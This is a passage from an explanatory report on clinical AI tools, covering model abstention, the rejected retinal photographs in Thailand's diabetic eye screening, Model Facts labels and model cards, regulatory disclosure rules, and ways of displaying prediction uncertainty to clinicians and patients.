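| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
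|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions returned unneeded treatments to their level without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, although they had all confirmed in writing beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen, such as one for heart failure, may have distracted them from the missing one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced group was small and differed in other ways,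 such as age.

The patients without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain part of the change from that baseline. The comparison between the two randomised groups does not have this problem. The study made abstention look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A hospital should expect a figure closer to that in the worked example, where 140 of the 200 withheld predictions (70%) were correct.

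The results also weaken earlier estimates of the benefits of abstention. For example, in a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, Wang and colleagues proposed suppressing AI output to reduce automation bias. Jabbour and colleagues list that study among those that relied on simulation. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had a 38% error rate without AI, which a simulation would have used for cases where the model deferred. The actual rate in those cases was 45%. The difference was not statistically significant, but on 200 withheld decisions it would mean 90 errors instead of 76.

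### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Thailand's health ministry set out to screen 60% of the country's diabetes patients each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google supplied software that could answer in under ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used it at 11 clinics, based on observation and interviews.

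The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and set the software to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Staff told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated at sending away patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared causing needless hardship, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

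The rejections would also have overwhelmed the specialists. Screening 60% of 4.5 million patients means 2.7 million a year. If one in five had a rejected image, specialists would receive 540,000 referrals, or 2,700 each, in addition to the patients in whom the software had found disease.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the study's lead researcher explains that the team changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's records before the patient had to travel. This moved the work of sorting out bad images from patients to specialists, who could do it faster but still needed time for it.

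Accepting more images would have carried its own risk. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites evidence that about half of patients with unreadable images have significant eye disease, so treating a rejected image as a normal result would be dangerous. In the same study, human readers judged from 3% to 27% of images unreadable, so even experts disagree about where to set the threshold.

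*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a Thai trial that screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The software detected 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Of the patients screened, 31.5% received a referral for diabetic eye disease, unreadable images or poor vision. A clinic planning to use the software would need to know that figure, and the share due to unreadable images alone, as much as the software's accuracy.

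### Who gets no answer

A model can also abstain more often for some groups of patients than for others. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* (2022) notes that cataracts, which cloud the lens, often make retinal photographs unreadable and are common in poorer countries. Cataracts are also more common in old age. Suppose a clinic screens 800 patients under 70 and 200 older ones, and the software rejects images from 15% of the younger group (120 people) and 40% of the older group (80 people). The overall rejection rate is 20%, but older patients, who are a fifth of those screened, make up two-fifths of those who have to travel because their images were rejected.

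The accuracy figures wouldn't show this, because they usually cover only the patients who got an answer. A cut-off based on uncertainty could have the same effect. The chemotherapy model that Riley and colleagues cite made less certain predictions for Black patients, so such a cut-off would withhold more of their predictions. If those patients then wait longer or see a less experienced clinician, the cut-off will have made their care worse, even though it was meant as a safety measure.

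Deferral can also reduce unfairness if the model is less accurate for one group but the people who take over are not. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it partly for this purpose in 2017. Bondi and colleagues point out that such work did not model how people respond to being told that a model has deferred. A hospital should therefore measure, for each group it cares about, how many patients get no prediction, how long they wait and how often the final decision is wrong.

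The hospital also needs to write down who acts on each kind of flag and what happens if nobody does. For the invented sepsis model, the rules might be:

| Reason for the flag | What the screen shows | Who acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cell count missing | No estimate, and a request for the test | The nurse orders it | The nurse in charge gets a reminder after 30 minutes |
| Pulse entered as 800 | No estimate, and the rejected value | The nurse measures the pulse again | The nurse in charge gets a reminder after 10 minutes |
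| Chemotherapy in the past 30 days | No estimate, and the reason | An emergency doctor examines the patient within 15 minutes | The software pages the senior doctor |
| Unusual combination of plausible readings | The estimate with a warning | The treating clinician decides | The usual sepsis checks continue |

The hospital can meet the time limits only if it has enough staff. If 20 patients a night trigger the chemotherapy rule and each examination takes 15 minutes, the hospital needs an extra five hours of a doctor's time a night. If it can't provide them, those patients will wait for a doctor without an estimate.

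## Writing the label and the model card

Buyers and clinicians need to know a model's limits before they see their first flagged case, and they usually learn them from a document. Two well-known formats for this document are the Model Facts label, written for clinicians, and the model card, written for a wider audience.

### The Model Facts label

The label came out of a discussion at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. A team there had built a model that predicts, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The developers wanted doctors to use it to start earlier conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who goes to intensive care.

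*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which reports on the Duke model, includes a one-page fact sheet that warns against using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit treatment. The team included the warning because they recalled a pneumonia model, described in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used such a model to ration intensive care could have denied it to patients who were surviving because of it.

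Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, turned the fact sheet into a general format with seven parts:

1. Name, locale and version.
2. A summary of what the model does.
3. The mechanism, or how the software calculates the score.
4. Validation and performance, including results from the local population.
5. Uses and directions.
6. Warnings.
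7. Other information, such as links to publications.

Papers about models rarely discuss uses or warnings. The published example, for a sepsis model, has four warnings. Clinicians should not use the model in settings where no one has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. They also should not use the score to assign treatment automatically.

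Sendak and colleagues also argue that the AUROC gives no useful guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert, and that the share of alerts that are correct is more helpful. They want a hospital committee to approve each label, much as existing committees oversee medicines, and a new label whenever a model moves to a new setting.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed the model card for machine learning in general. The card has nine sections, and its intended readers include developers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

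| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that could change performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds and how uncertain the results are |
| Evaluation data | Which data tested the model, and why the developer chose them |
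| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least how groups are distributed in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further testing needed |

The section on factors is the most useful addition for medicine. The developer lists the factors likely to affect performance, then the factors tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. For the invented sepsis model, recent chemotherapy would be on the first list but not the second.

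Breaking down the results by group can also change the advice about use. One example in the paper is a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its smile labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women. The paper suggests using the model where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, such as in an application that picks out "fun moments".

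### A label for the invented model

The label below is for the three hospitals that supplied the data. It is mainly about what a clinician would do differently. The details of the data are in the full domain statement.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, locale, version | Emergency sepsis model; the three original hospitals; version 1.0 |
| Summary | Estimates an adult emergency patient's probability of sepsis within 24 hours |
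| Mechanism | Uses age, temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and white cell count; alerts at 15% or more |
| Performance | In 12,000 test visits, 360 of 1,500 alerts were right (24%), and 240 of 600 sepsis cases had no alert |
| Directions | After an alert, examine the patient and consider a lactate test |
| Do not use | After chemotherapy in the past 30 days; on wards or in intensive care; to allocate intensive-care beds; to send a patient home; to start antibiotics automatically |
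| Other information | Full domain statement, contact for problems, date of next review |

The warning about sending patients home follows from the performance figures. Of the 10,500 visits without an alert, 240 led to sepsis, or about 1 in 44.

A second table gives the results by age group, with 95% confidence intervals for the share of cases caught.

| Age | Visits | Sepsis cases | Cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
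|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 64 | 7,850 | 192 | 123 (64%; 57% to 71%) | 123 of 633 (19%) |
| 65 to 90 | 4,000 | 400 | 232 (58%; 53% to 63%) | 232 of 832 (28%) |
| Over 90 | 150 | 8 | 5 (too few to judge) | 5 of 35 (too few to judge) |

The model's alerts are right more often in people aged 65 to 90 than in younger adults because 10% of the older group have sepsis, compared with 2.4% of the younger group. A reader who saw only the last column might think the model works better in the older group, when it may miss more of their cases.

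The oldest group is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. A model card should include results for combinations of factors, but small numbers limit these too. Dividing the 192 younger patients with sepsis by sex, and then by ethnic group, would leave groups too small to judge.

The fourth hospital would need its own label. Until someone corrected the miscalibration, the label would have to show that about 24% of local patients assigned a 12% risk developed sepsis.

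### What manufacturers disclose

Several research teams have checked how much of this information manufacturers make public. In the United States, the teams usually search the summaries that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises a device.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 such devices authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity. Patients' sex appeared in 43.5% and their race or ethnicity in 15.5%. The 29.2% figure probably makes reporting look worse than it is, because three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, and some radiology software outlines organs or sharpens images instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. But the summary for any device tested on patients could include their sex,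 and most summaries did not. Race and ethnicity are reported more often than before. An earlier review, which Almarie and colleagues cite, found them reported for 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023.

*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer review, covering 1,016 devices, but it applies a less demanding standard. It reports that 55.8% of the summaries gave specific information about the algorithm, 28.6% used only basic AI terms and 15.6% gave no detail about AI at all. A summary counted as specific if it mentioned "machine learning", "deep learning" or a common type of neural network, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from those terms about where the model works. A prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start of the test,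 was cited for fewer than one in five devices.

European buyers can find even less in official records. Manufacturers need a CE mark to sell a device in the European Union, but *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) notes that the public cannot access detailed information about the functions of CE-marked products. Researchers therefore have to rely on what manufacturers publish or agree to send them.

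*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked medical imaging products on 55 questions, giving 1 point for a full answer, half a point for a partial one and none for missing information. The median score was 29.1% of the maximum. The highest, 60.9%, went to Vara, the company behind the German breast-screening software, and the lowest was 6.4%. The four products without any scientific publication scored lowest.

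| Information available to the public | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What data the product takes in | 14 |
| What output it gives | 14 |
| Summary of the method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |
| Which scanners or other instruments produced the data | 2 |

Every manufacturer explained what its product does, but few gave the facts a hospital needs to compare its own patients and scanners with the training data. The sample is small and may not represent other specialties.

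These audits measure only public disclosure, and a hospital that buys a device may receive more information in its instructions for use. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no demographic information about the test patients for 95.5% of devices, but it acknowledges that the summaries may omit material the manufacturer gave the FDA. Even so, a buyer drawing up a shortlist often has only the public documents.

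HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which only 3 of 1,357 authorised devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. An honest label for almost any of the others would have to disclose that nobody has shown whether patients do better when clinicians use the device.

### The US rule on source attributes

For about two years, US regulations made this kind of disclosure a condition of certifying medical records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment programme, and 99% of them had it in 2024.

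ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified software to supply "source attributes" for their predictive tools from the start of 2025. These included the intended use, the target patients, known risks, the training data and the results of external validation. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

The final version of the rule covered only tools that a developer supplied as part of its own certified product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It therefore applied to a sepsis model that came with the record software, but not to one that the hospital had built itself. Healthcare Dive reports that developers had to give access only to "a limited set of identified users".

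In December 2025, HHS proposed scrapping the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. HHS added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It had also found no evidence that the rule had led hospitals to test algorithms on local data or remove poor ones. ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but HHS said such benefits were not appearing. It also cited the cost to developers, the lack of similar duties for other technology companies and a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

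The American Hospital Association and California's attorney general objected. In a letter of February 2026, the California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry into hospitals' use of such tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition later introduced model cards in 36 health systems. The department argued that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use.

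ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December 2026. After public comments, ONC dropped many of its other plans, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it went ahead with the change to predictive tools. According to the National Law Review, the rule removes the requirements to supply source attributes for these tools, to let users see and modify those attributes, and to manage the tools' risks.

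Developers may still provide the information. But Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many capabilities the rule no longer requires will depend on contracts and market expectations. It advises hospitals to review their agreements. A hospital that wants a domain statement and an update with each new version should write both into the contract.

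### Did nobody read them?

HHS said only that it had no public evidence that anyone used the information, which is different from having evidence that nobody did. How strongly the lack of public evidence suggests that nobody used it depends on how likely use was to leave a public trace.

Suppose that before looking for evidence, an official thinks there is a 50% chance that hospitals use the information. If they do, there is perhaps a 5% chance that someone publishes proof within a year. Finding no proof after a year would then lower the probability of use only from 50% to 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1), or about 49%. If ONC had required developers to report how often users opened the information, proof of use would almost certainly have appeared, so its absence would have been strong evidence that hospitals did not use it. Software can easily record how often users open the information,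 but HHS cited no such counts.

The information had also been available for only about a year when the proposal appeared at the end of 2025. A hospital that had chosen its sepsis model in 2023 would have had little reason to look at it until it next reviewed the model or its contract.

The most important readers may also be few. A hospital might use a model on 50,000 visits a year after one person has read the statement carefully, compared the patients it describes with the hospital's own, and asked for a test. The statement would then have been useful even if bedside clinicians never opened it. HHS mentioned administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so it did not overlook buyers entirely, but the developers' claim about lack of time was about clinical users. Some hospitals have staff who could use the information. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*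 (2026) cites a survey in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI checked its accuracy and 56.9% checked it for bias.

The objectors' evidence has gaps too. The coalition's survey shows that its members value transparency, but people often value documents they never read. California's inquiry began in 2022, before the information existed, so it is better evidence for disclosure in general than for this form of it. The claim that clinicians lack time is plausible, although it came from companies that wanted to get rid of the cost.

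Outside medicine, some evidence suggests that model cards affect which models people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards for general AI models, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Those readers were choosing a model, as hospital buyers do, but they could try another one for free.

The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether source attributes were useful. ONC could have found out by collecting access counts for another year and asking a sample of hospitals whether the information had changed a purchase, a setting or a local test.

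### What doctors do with drug warnings

Drug labels have a much longer history, and researchers can compare them with prescription records. The strongest warning on a US drug label appears in a black box at the top. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings for cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. The manufacturer also wrote to doctors.

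Smalley and colleagues reported the effect in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2000. They counted the cisapride users at three sites who, according to the label, should not have been taking the drug.

| Site | Year before the warning | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 28% |
| C | 60% | 58% |

The manufacturer withdrew the drug from general sale in the United States in 2000.

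Other boxed warnings have worked better. In a 2006 study of almost a million members of ten US health plans, Wagner and colleagues found that doctors almost never prescribed either of two drugs that affect heart rhythm with the medicines its boxed warning ruled out. But when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, 49.6% of patients started the drug without one.

Neither study measured whether doctors read the label. A doctor may read a warning and decide that the benefit outweighs the risk, or may avoid a dangerous drug combination only because a pharmacist or a computer caught it. Pharmacists' checks may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of instruction in the second study, since a pharmacist can stop a forbidden combination but may not know whether a patient has had a blood test.

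If the pattern holds for predictive models, busy people will often skip an instruction such as "Compare a year of local predictions with outcomes", so the hospital should assign the comparison to a named person and set a deadline.

### Placement, length and timing

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with clinicians and AI experts. Participants wanted the information inside the software and available whenever they used it. A link beside the score could open the one-page label. If the label were on the hospital's intranet, a nurse would have to remember that it exists, leave the patient's record and search for it. Sendak and colleagues did not resolve the case of a clinician who receives a text message and can't tell that a model produced it. The simplest remedy is to name the model in the message and include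 the link.

The label should stay at one page, followed by the full domain statement for buyers and the committee that oversees the model. Clinicians in the interviews complained of developers' jargon and preferred statistical terms they had learned in training, such as false positives. "76 of every 100 alerts are false" is easier to use than an AUROC of 0.86. Researchers who study risk communication also advise against relying on words alone, so a small chart of true and false alerts may help. These design choices are sensible, but the label still needs testing. Sendak and colleagues presented theirs as a draft for others to test and criticise, whereas researchers have run several randomised trials of "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a drug's benefits and harms.

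When to provide the information depends on the reader. Buyers need the full statement before signing. One interviewee suggested that clinicians are more likely to remember a short training session if they can use the model the same day, so a hospital should not train everyone a month before launch. After an update, a notice of two or three lines about what has changed is more likely to be read than a complete new label. For the invented model, the notice might read: "Version 1.1. Now tested in patients over 90. Still not tested after recent chemotherapy."

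## Showing uncertainty on the screen

A label describes a model in general, but on the screen the developer has perhaps one line to show how uncertain a single prediction is. Most use it for a bare number. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 papers on clinical tools that were in use, tested in practice or publicly available. In 68 cases, the tool gave a simple statement such as "risk of X = 70%". Only a few gave a frequency, an interval or a picture.

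### One result in four formats

The invented sepsis model's estimate for the 67-year-old woman could appear in any of these forms.

| Format | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Risk of sepsis: 12% |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 emergency patients with readings like hers, about 12 develop sepsis within 24 hours and 88 do not |
| Interval | Risk of sepsis within 24 hours: 12% (95% interval 8% to 17%) |
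| Verbal category | Low risk of sepsis |

A bare percentage leaves readers to guess what it is a percentage of. Gray and colleagues entered a test patient into a tool for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and got a risk of 31%. That could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of her time asleep. A natural frequency avoids this problem because it specifies the group being counted. However, it describes the average of a group, while the doctor has to decide about one patient.

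Of the four, only the interval shows that the woman's risk could be above the 15% alert threshold. The verbal category is the worst because 12% is more than twice the average risk of 5%, and "low" would reassure a nurse who ought to keep watching.

The table below also covers other formats. An icon array is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with the affected ones in a different colour. The entries for prediction sets and missing inputs are based on how those formats work, not on experiments.

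| Format | What readers learn | What they may misread | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The size of the risk | Which patients and what period it covers | Comparing a risk with a known threshold |
| Natural frequency | How many similar patients have the outcome | The group average as a fact about this patient | Discussing a choice with a patient |
| Interval | How far off the estimate could be | The top of the range as the prediction | Whether to wait or order another test |
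| Verbal category | Roughly how high the risk is | The number behind the word | Quick sorting, with the number beside it |
| Colour or shading | Which cases to look at first | Whether the colour means risk or certainty | Scanning a list of patients |
| Icon array | The share of patients affected | Very small risks, which need too many figures | Explaining a risk face to face |
| Prediction set | Which diagnoses remain on the list | Listed diagnoses as equally likely, or the rest as impossible | Choosing a test to tell them apart |
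| List of missing inputs | What the estimate lacks | An empty list as proof that the estimate is right | Getting the missing data |

Gray and colleagues describe one tool that uses green for low risk and another that uses greener shades for results with smaller errors. Someone who works with both could easily see green on a confident prediction of high risk and think the patient is safe.

### The numbers people attach to words

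People interpret words such as "rare" and "common" very differently, though many clinicians use them instead of numbers because they expect patients to find words easier. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled 33 studies of people without medical training. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%. "Common" averaged 59%, with answers from 10% to 100%. One patient may therefore give a "rare" side effect a higher probability than another gives a "common" one.

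Official definitions of words like "rare" can make misunderstanding worse. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. "Common" means 1% to 10%. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of answers fell outside the official range. By contrast, the UN's climate panel defines "likely" as 66% to 100%, and lay readers take the word to mean 72% on average, which is within that range. A definition is more likely to work if it stays close to ordinary usage.

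Doctors also vary in how they interpret terms that express certainty. In *Communication in radiology*, radiologists at a cancer centre and their referring physicians ranked the certainty of terms used in reports. "Suggestive of" averaged 7.8 among the radiologists and 7.6 among the referring physicians, but individual rankings of the terms varied widely. A physician may therefore interpret a term differently from the radiologist who wrote it, even when the group averages are similar. Most participants supported a standard vocabulary, including 86% of the referring physicians and just under 70% of the radiologists.

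A word can also be ambiguous about what it describes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. Its example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer's category "carcinogenic to humans", which includes both processed meat and cigarettes. The category reflects how strong the evidence is, but many people take it to mean that the two are equally dangerous. Similarly, a nurse could take "low confidence" beside a sepsis score to mean that sepsis is unlikely, when the developer meant that the model's training data included few patients like this one.

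The simplest remedy is to print the numerical probability next to the word every time. A separate key is not enough, since people often ignore separate guidelines for translating words into numbers, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*. Andreadis and colleagues examined preferences in 12 groups, and in 10 of them most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

### Experiments that compare formats

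The format used to show uncertainty can affect whether people understand it, how much they trust the model and what they decide. A format may change one of these without changing the others, so it matters which of them a study measured.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) mainly measured decisions. The researchers asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 photographs, three of which showed cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 photographs (80%). Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing its suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays and counted how often people changed a correct answer to match a wrong suggestion.

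| What participants saw with the suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No confidence figure | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| The model's raw confidence, as a percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated confidence, as a percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated confidence, as a frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

No format reduced overreliance by a statistically significant amount. The frequency did help in other ways. Only the people who saw it became more likely to switch as the model's confidence rose. When a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by an average of 13 points if the screen showed no figure, but fell by an average of 2.5 points if it showed the frequency. Participants did not feel they understood the frequency any better than the percentages.

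Developers should be cautious about this result, because the study did not test a plain "72 in 100". For a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants read on the screen that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. But a calibrated 72% means about 72 of 100 similar cases are benign, so anyone who remembered the 51 would be too doubtful. The awkward wording may have helped simply by making people slow down. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

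Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, measured trust, confidence and changes in decisions, but not comprehension. Participants saw predictions of how a patient's memory and thinking would change over two years, coloured green for normal, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's disease. One version of the display had a black strip at the edge when uncertainty was high. The other had the strip and also made the colours darker and duller as uncertainty rose.

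The 37 general participants, mostly graduate students, trusted the simple strip more than the shading while making decisions (7.2 against 6.2 out of 10). Some complained that the shaded images looked blurred, which is understandable when colour also shows the diagnosis. But afterwards they rated the shaded version as more reliable (6.9 against 4.9). They reported more confidence in their decisions with the strip, but the paper gives the same two averages for confidence as for a different comparison, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

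Ten experts in neurology, brain imaging and dementia research preferred the shading, but they too felt more confident with the strip. Their trust ratings for the two formats add up to exactly 10 on every scale (7.4 and 2.6 for reliability, for example), so they look more like a choice between the formats than separate ratings. The experts gave different answers for the same patient in 23 of 66 pairs of images, though ten experts with six patients each should make only 60 pairs. The study doesn't report which answers were right, so readers can't tell whether either format improved decisions.

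Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Sixteen staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent. They saw the forecast first as a single line and then with a 95% band around it, or in the reverse order. A third version added a chart of how accurate past forecasts had been.

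The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, taking off marks for days that people missed or wrongly named. Staff scored about 0.95 at finding the days that needed action, but only 0.28 to 0.50 at finding the days with the most or least uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained it.

Average confidence fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the plain line to 3.9 with the band. Trust scores and performance on the shared questions did not change significantly. Most people misread the band, so the drop in confidence was very unlikely to be well founded, although lower confidence could be appropriate if a forecast is uncertain. The band was the only way of showing uncertainty that the study tested, and a short text warning might do better.

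### Where the cut-offs fall

A developer who uses words or colours has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. Only 35 of the papers that Gray and colleagues reviewed explained this choice, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool labelled any risk below 50% low and any risk above 75% high. On that scale, an emergency patient with a 45% risk of sepsis would be "low risk".

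A better threshold reflects the harm that each error does. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as examining a patient unnecessarily. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm is 9p if nobody examines her and 1 − p if somebody does. The two are equal when p is 10%, so the alert should appear above 10%, and the woman with a 12% risk would get one. The invented model's 15% threshold is right only if a missed case is about 5.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary examination (0.85/0.15). Doctors and managers can debate that ratio much more usefully than the percentage. The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated.

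The hospital should help to set the threshold at which a model passes a case to a person. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes medicines and passes uncertain cases to a person. Only 5% wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting that threshold, though no other party had majority support.

### Always, or only when it matters

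Rollwagen and colleagues suggest showing a text warning when uncertainty passes a threshold and giving the details only to users who ask. This keeps the screen simple, but staff may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In the earlier example, the detector missed 40 of the 200 patients outside the model's domain, so staff would see no warning for those 40.

Width alone is also a poor reason to highlight an interval. A patient with a 60% risk and an interval from 40% to 80% needs attention wherever in that range the true risk lies. The woman's interval is much narrower, but it crosses the 15% threshold, so the uncertainty could change what the nurse does. A sensible rule is to make the interval available for every patient and highlight it only when it crosses a threshold for action. Warnings about patients outside the model's domain need their own rule, because their intervals may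 be narrow and wrong.

### Giving the cause and the next step

Clinicians want to see different things depending on why the model is uncertain. LaRocco and colleagues described two cases to clinicians in plain language. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, 71% wanted to see the competing options and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the system's data included too few similar patients, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation. These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, but they support showing a prediction set when no treatment is clearly favoured and withholding the estimate when the system has too little data on similar patients.

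An uncertainty score without a reason may not be enough to make people doubt a wrong prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. But some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts may have followed a misleading score rather than ignored it.

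Explanations also carry a risk. In the scheduling study, staff also received six suggested changes to a rota, with or without a short reason for each. When given reasons, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the rota, but they accepted about the same number of suggestions (4.5 against 4.4). The reasons may have reassured people without leading them to check the advice.

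The screen should also suggest what to do. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. For the woman, a useful message might be "Sepsis risk 12%, close to the alert threshold of 15%. A lactate test may help." If her white cell count were missing, the message should name that test and leave out the percentage.

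### Specialists, busy wards and patients

A specialist who has time to study a case can use an interval, a prediction set or shading, and may want to know how the developers tested the model. One expert in the Alzheimer's study warned that "Uncertainty is not a proof of validity". The link to the label would let specialists check whether anyone has tested the model on patients like theirs.

On a busy ward, one sentence with the risk, the cause and the next step is more practical than a chart. The 42 nurses surveyed for *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) had mixed opinions of a plain prediction and mostly negative opinions of a simple interval plot, which they found unclear. One nurse thought a more carefully calibrated interval could help in deciding whether to order a urine test, but wanted to know more about its accuracy first. In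 the German study, one scheduler said an uncertainty warning was of little use to an experienced planner, while another expected newcomers to use it often.

Patients need the risk as a number, with the group and period it applies to, and perhaps an icon array to look at during the explanation. The doctor could tell the woman, "Of 100 people with results like yours, about 12 develop sepsis by this time tomorrow. We'd like to do one more blood test to see whether you might be one of them." The doctor can leave out the interval unless the patient asks how reliable the figure is. Andreadis and colleagues could not draw conclusions about how education or skill with numbers affects the way people interpret risks. A doctor should therefore ask patients to repeat the risk in their own words rather than guess from their background how well they understand it.

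## Testing whether clinicians act on the information

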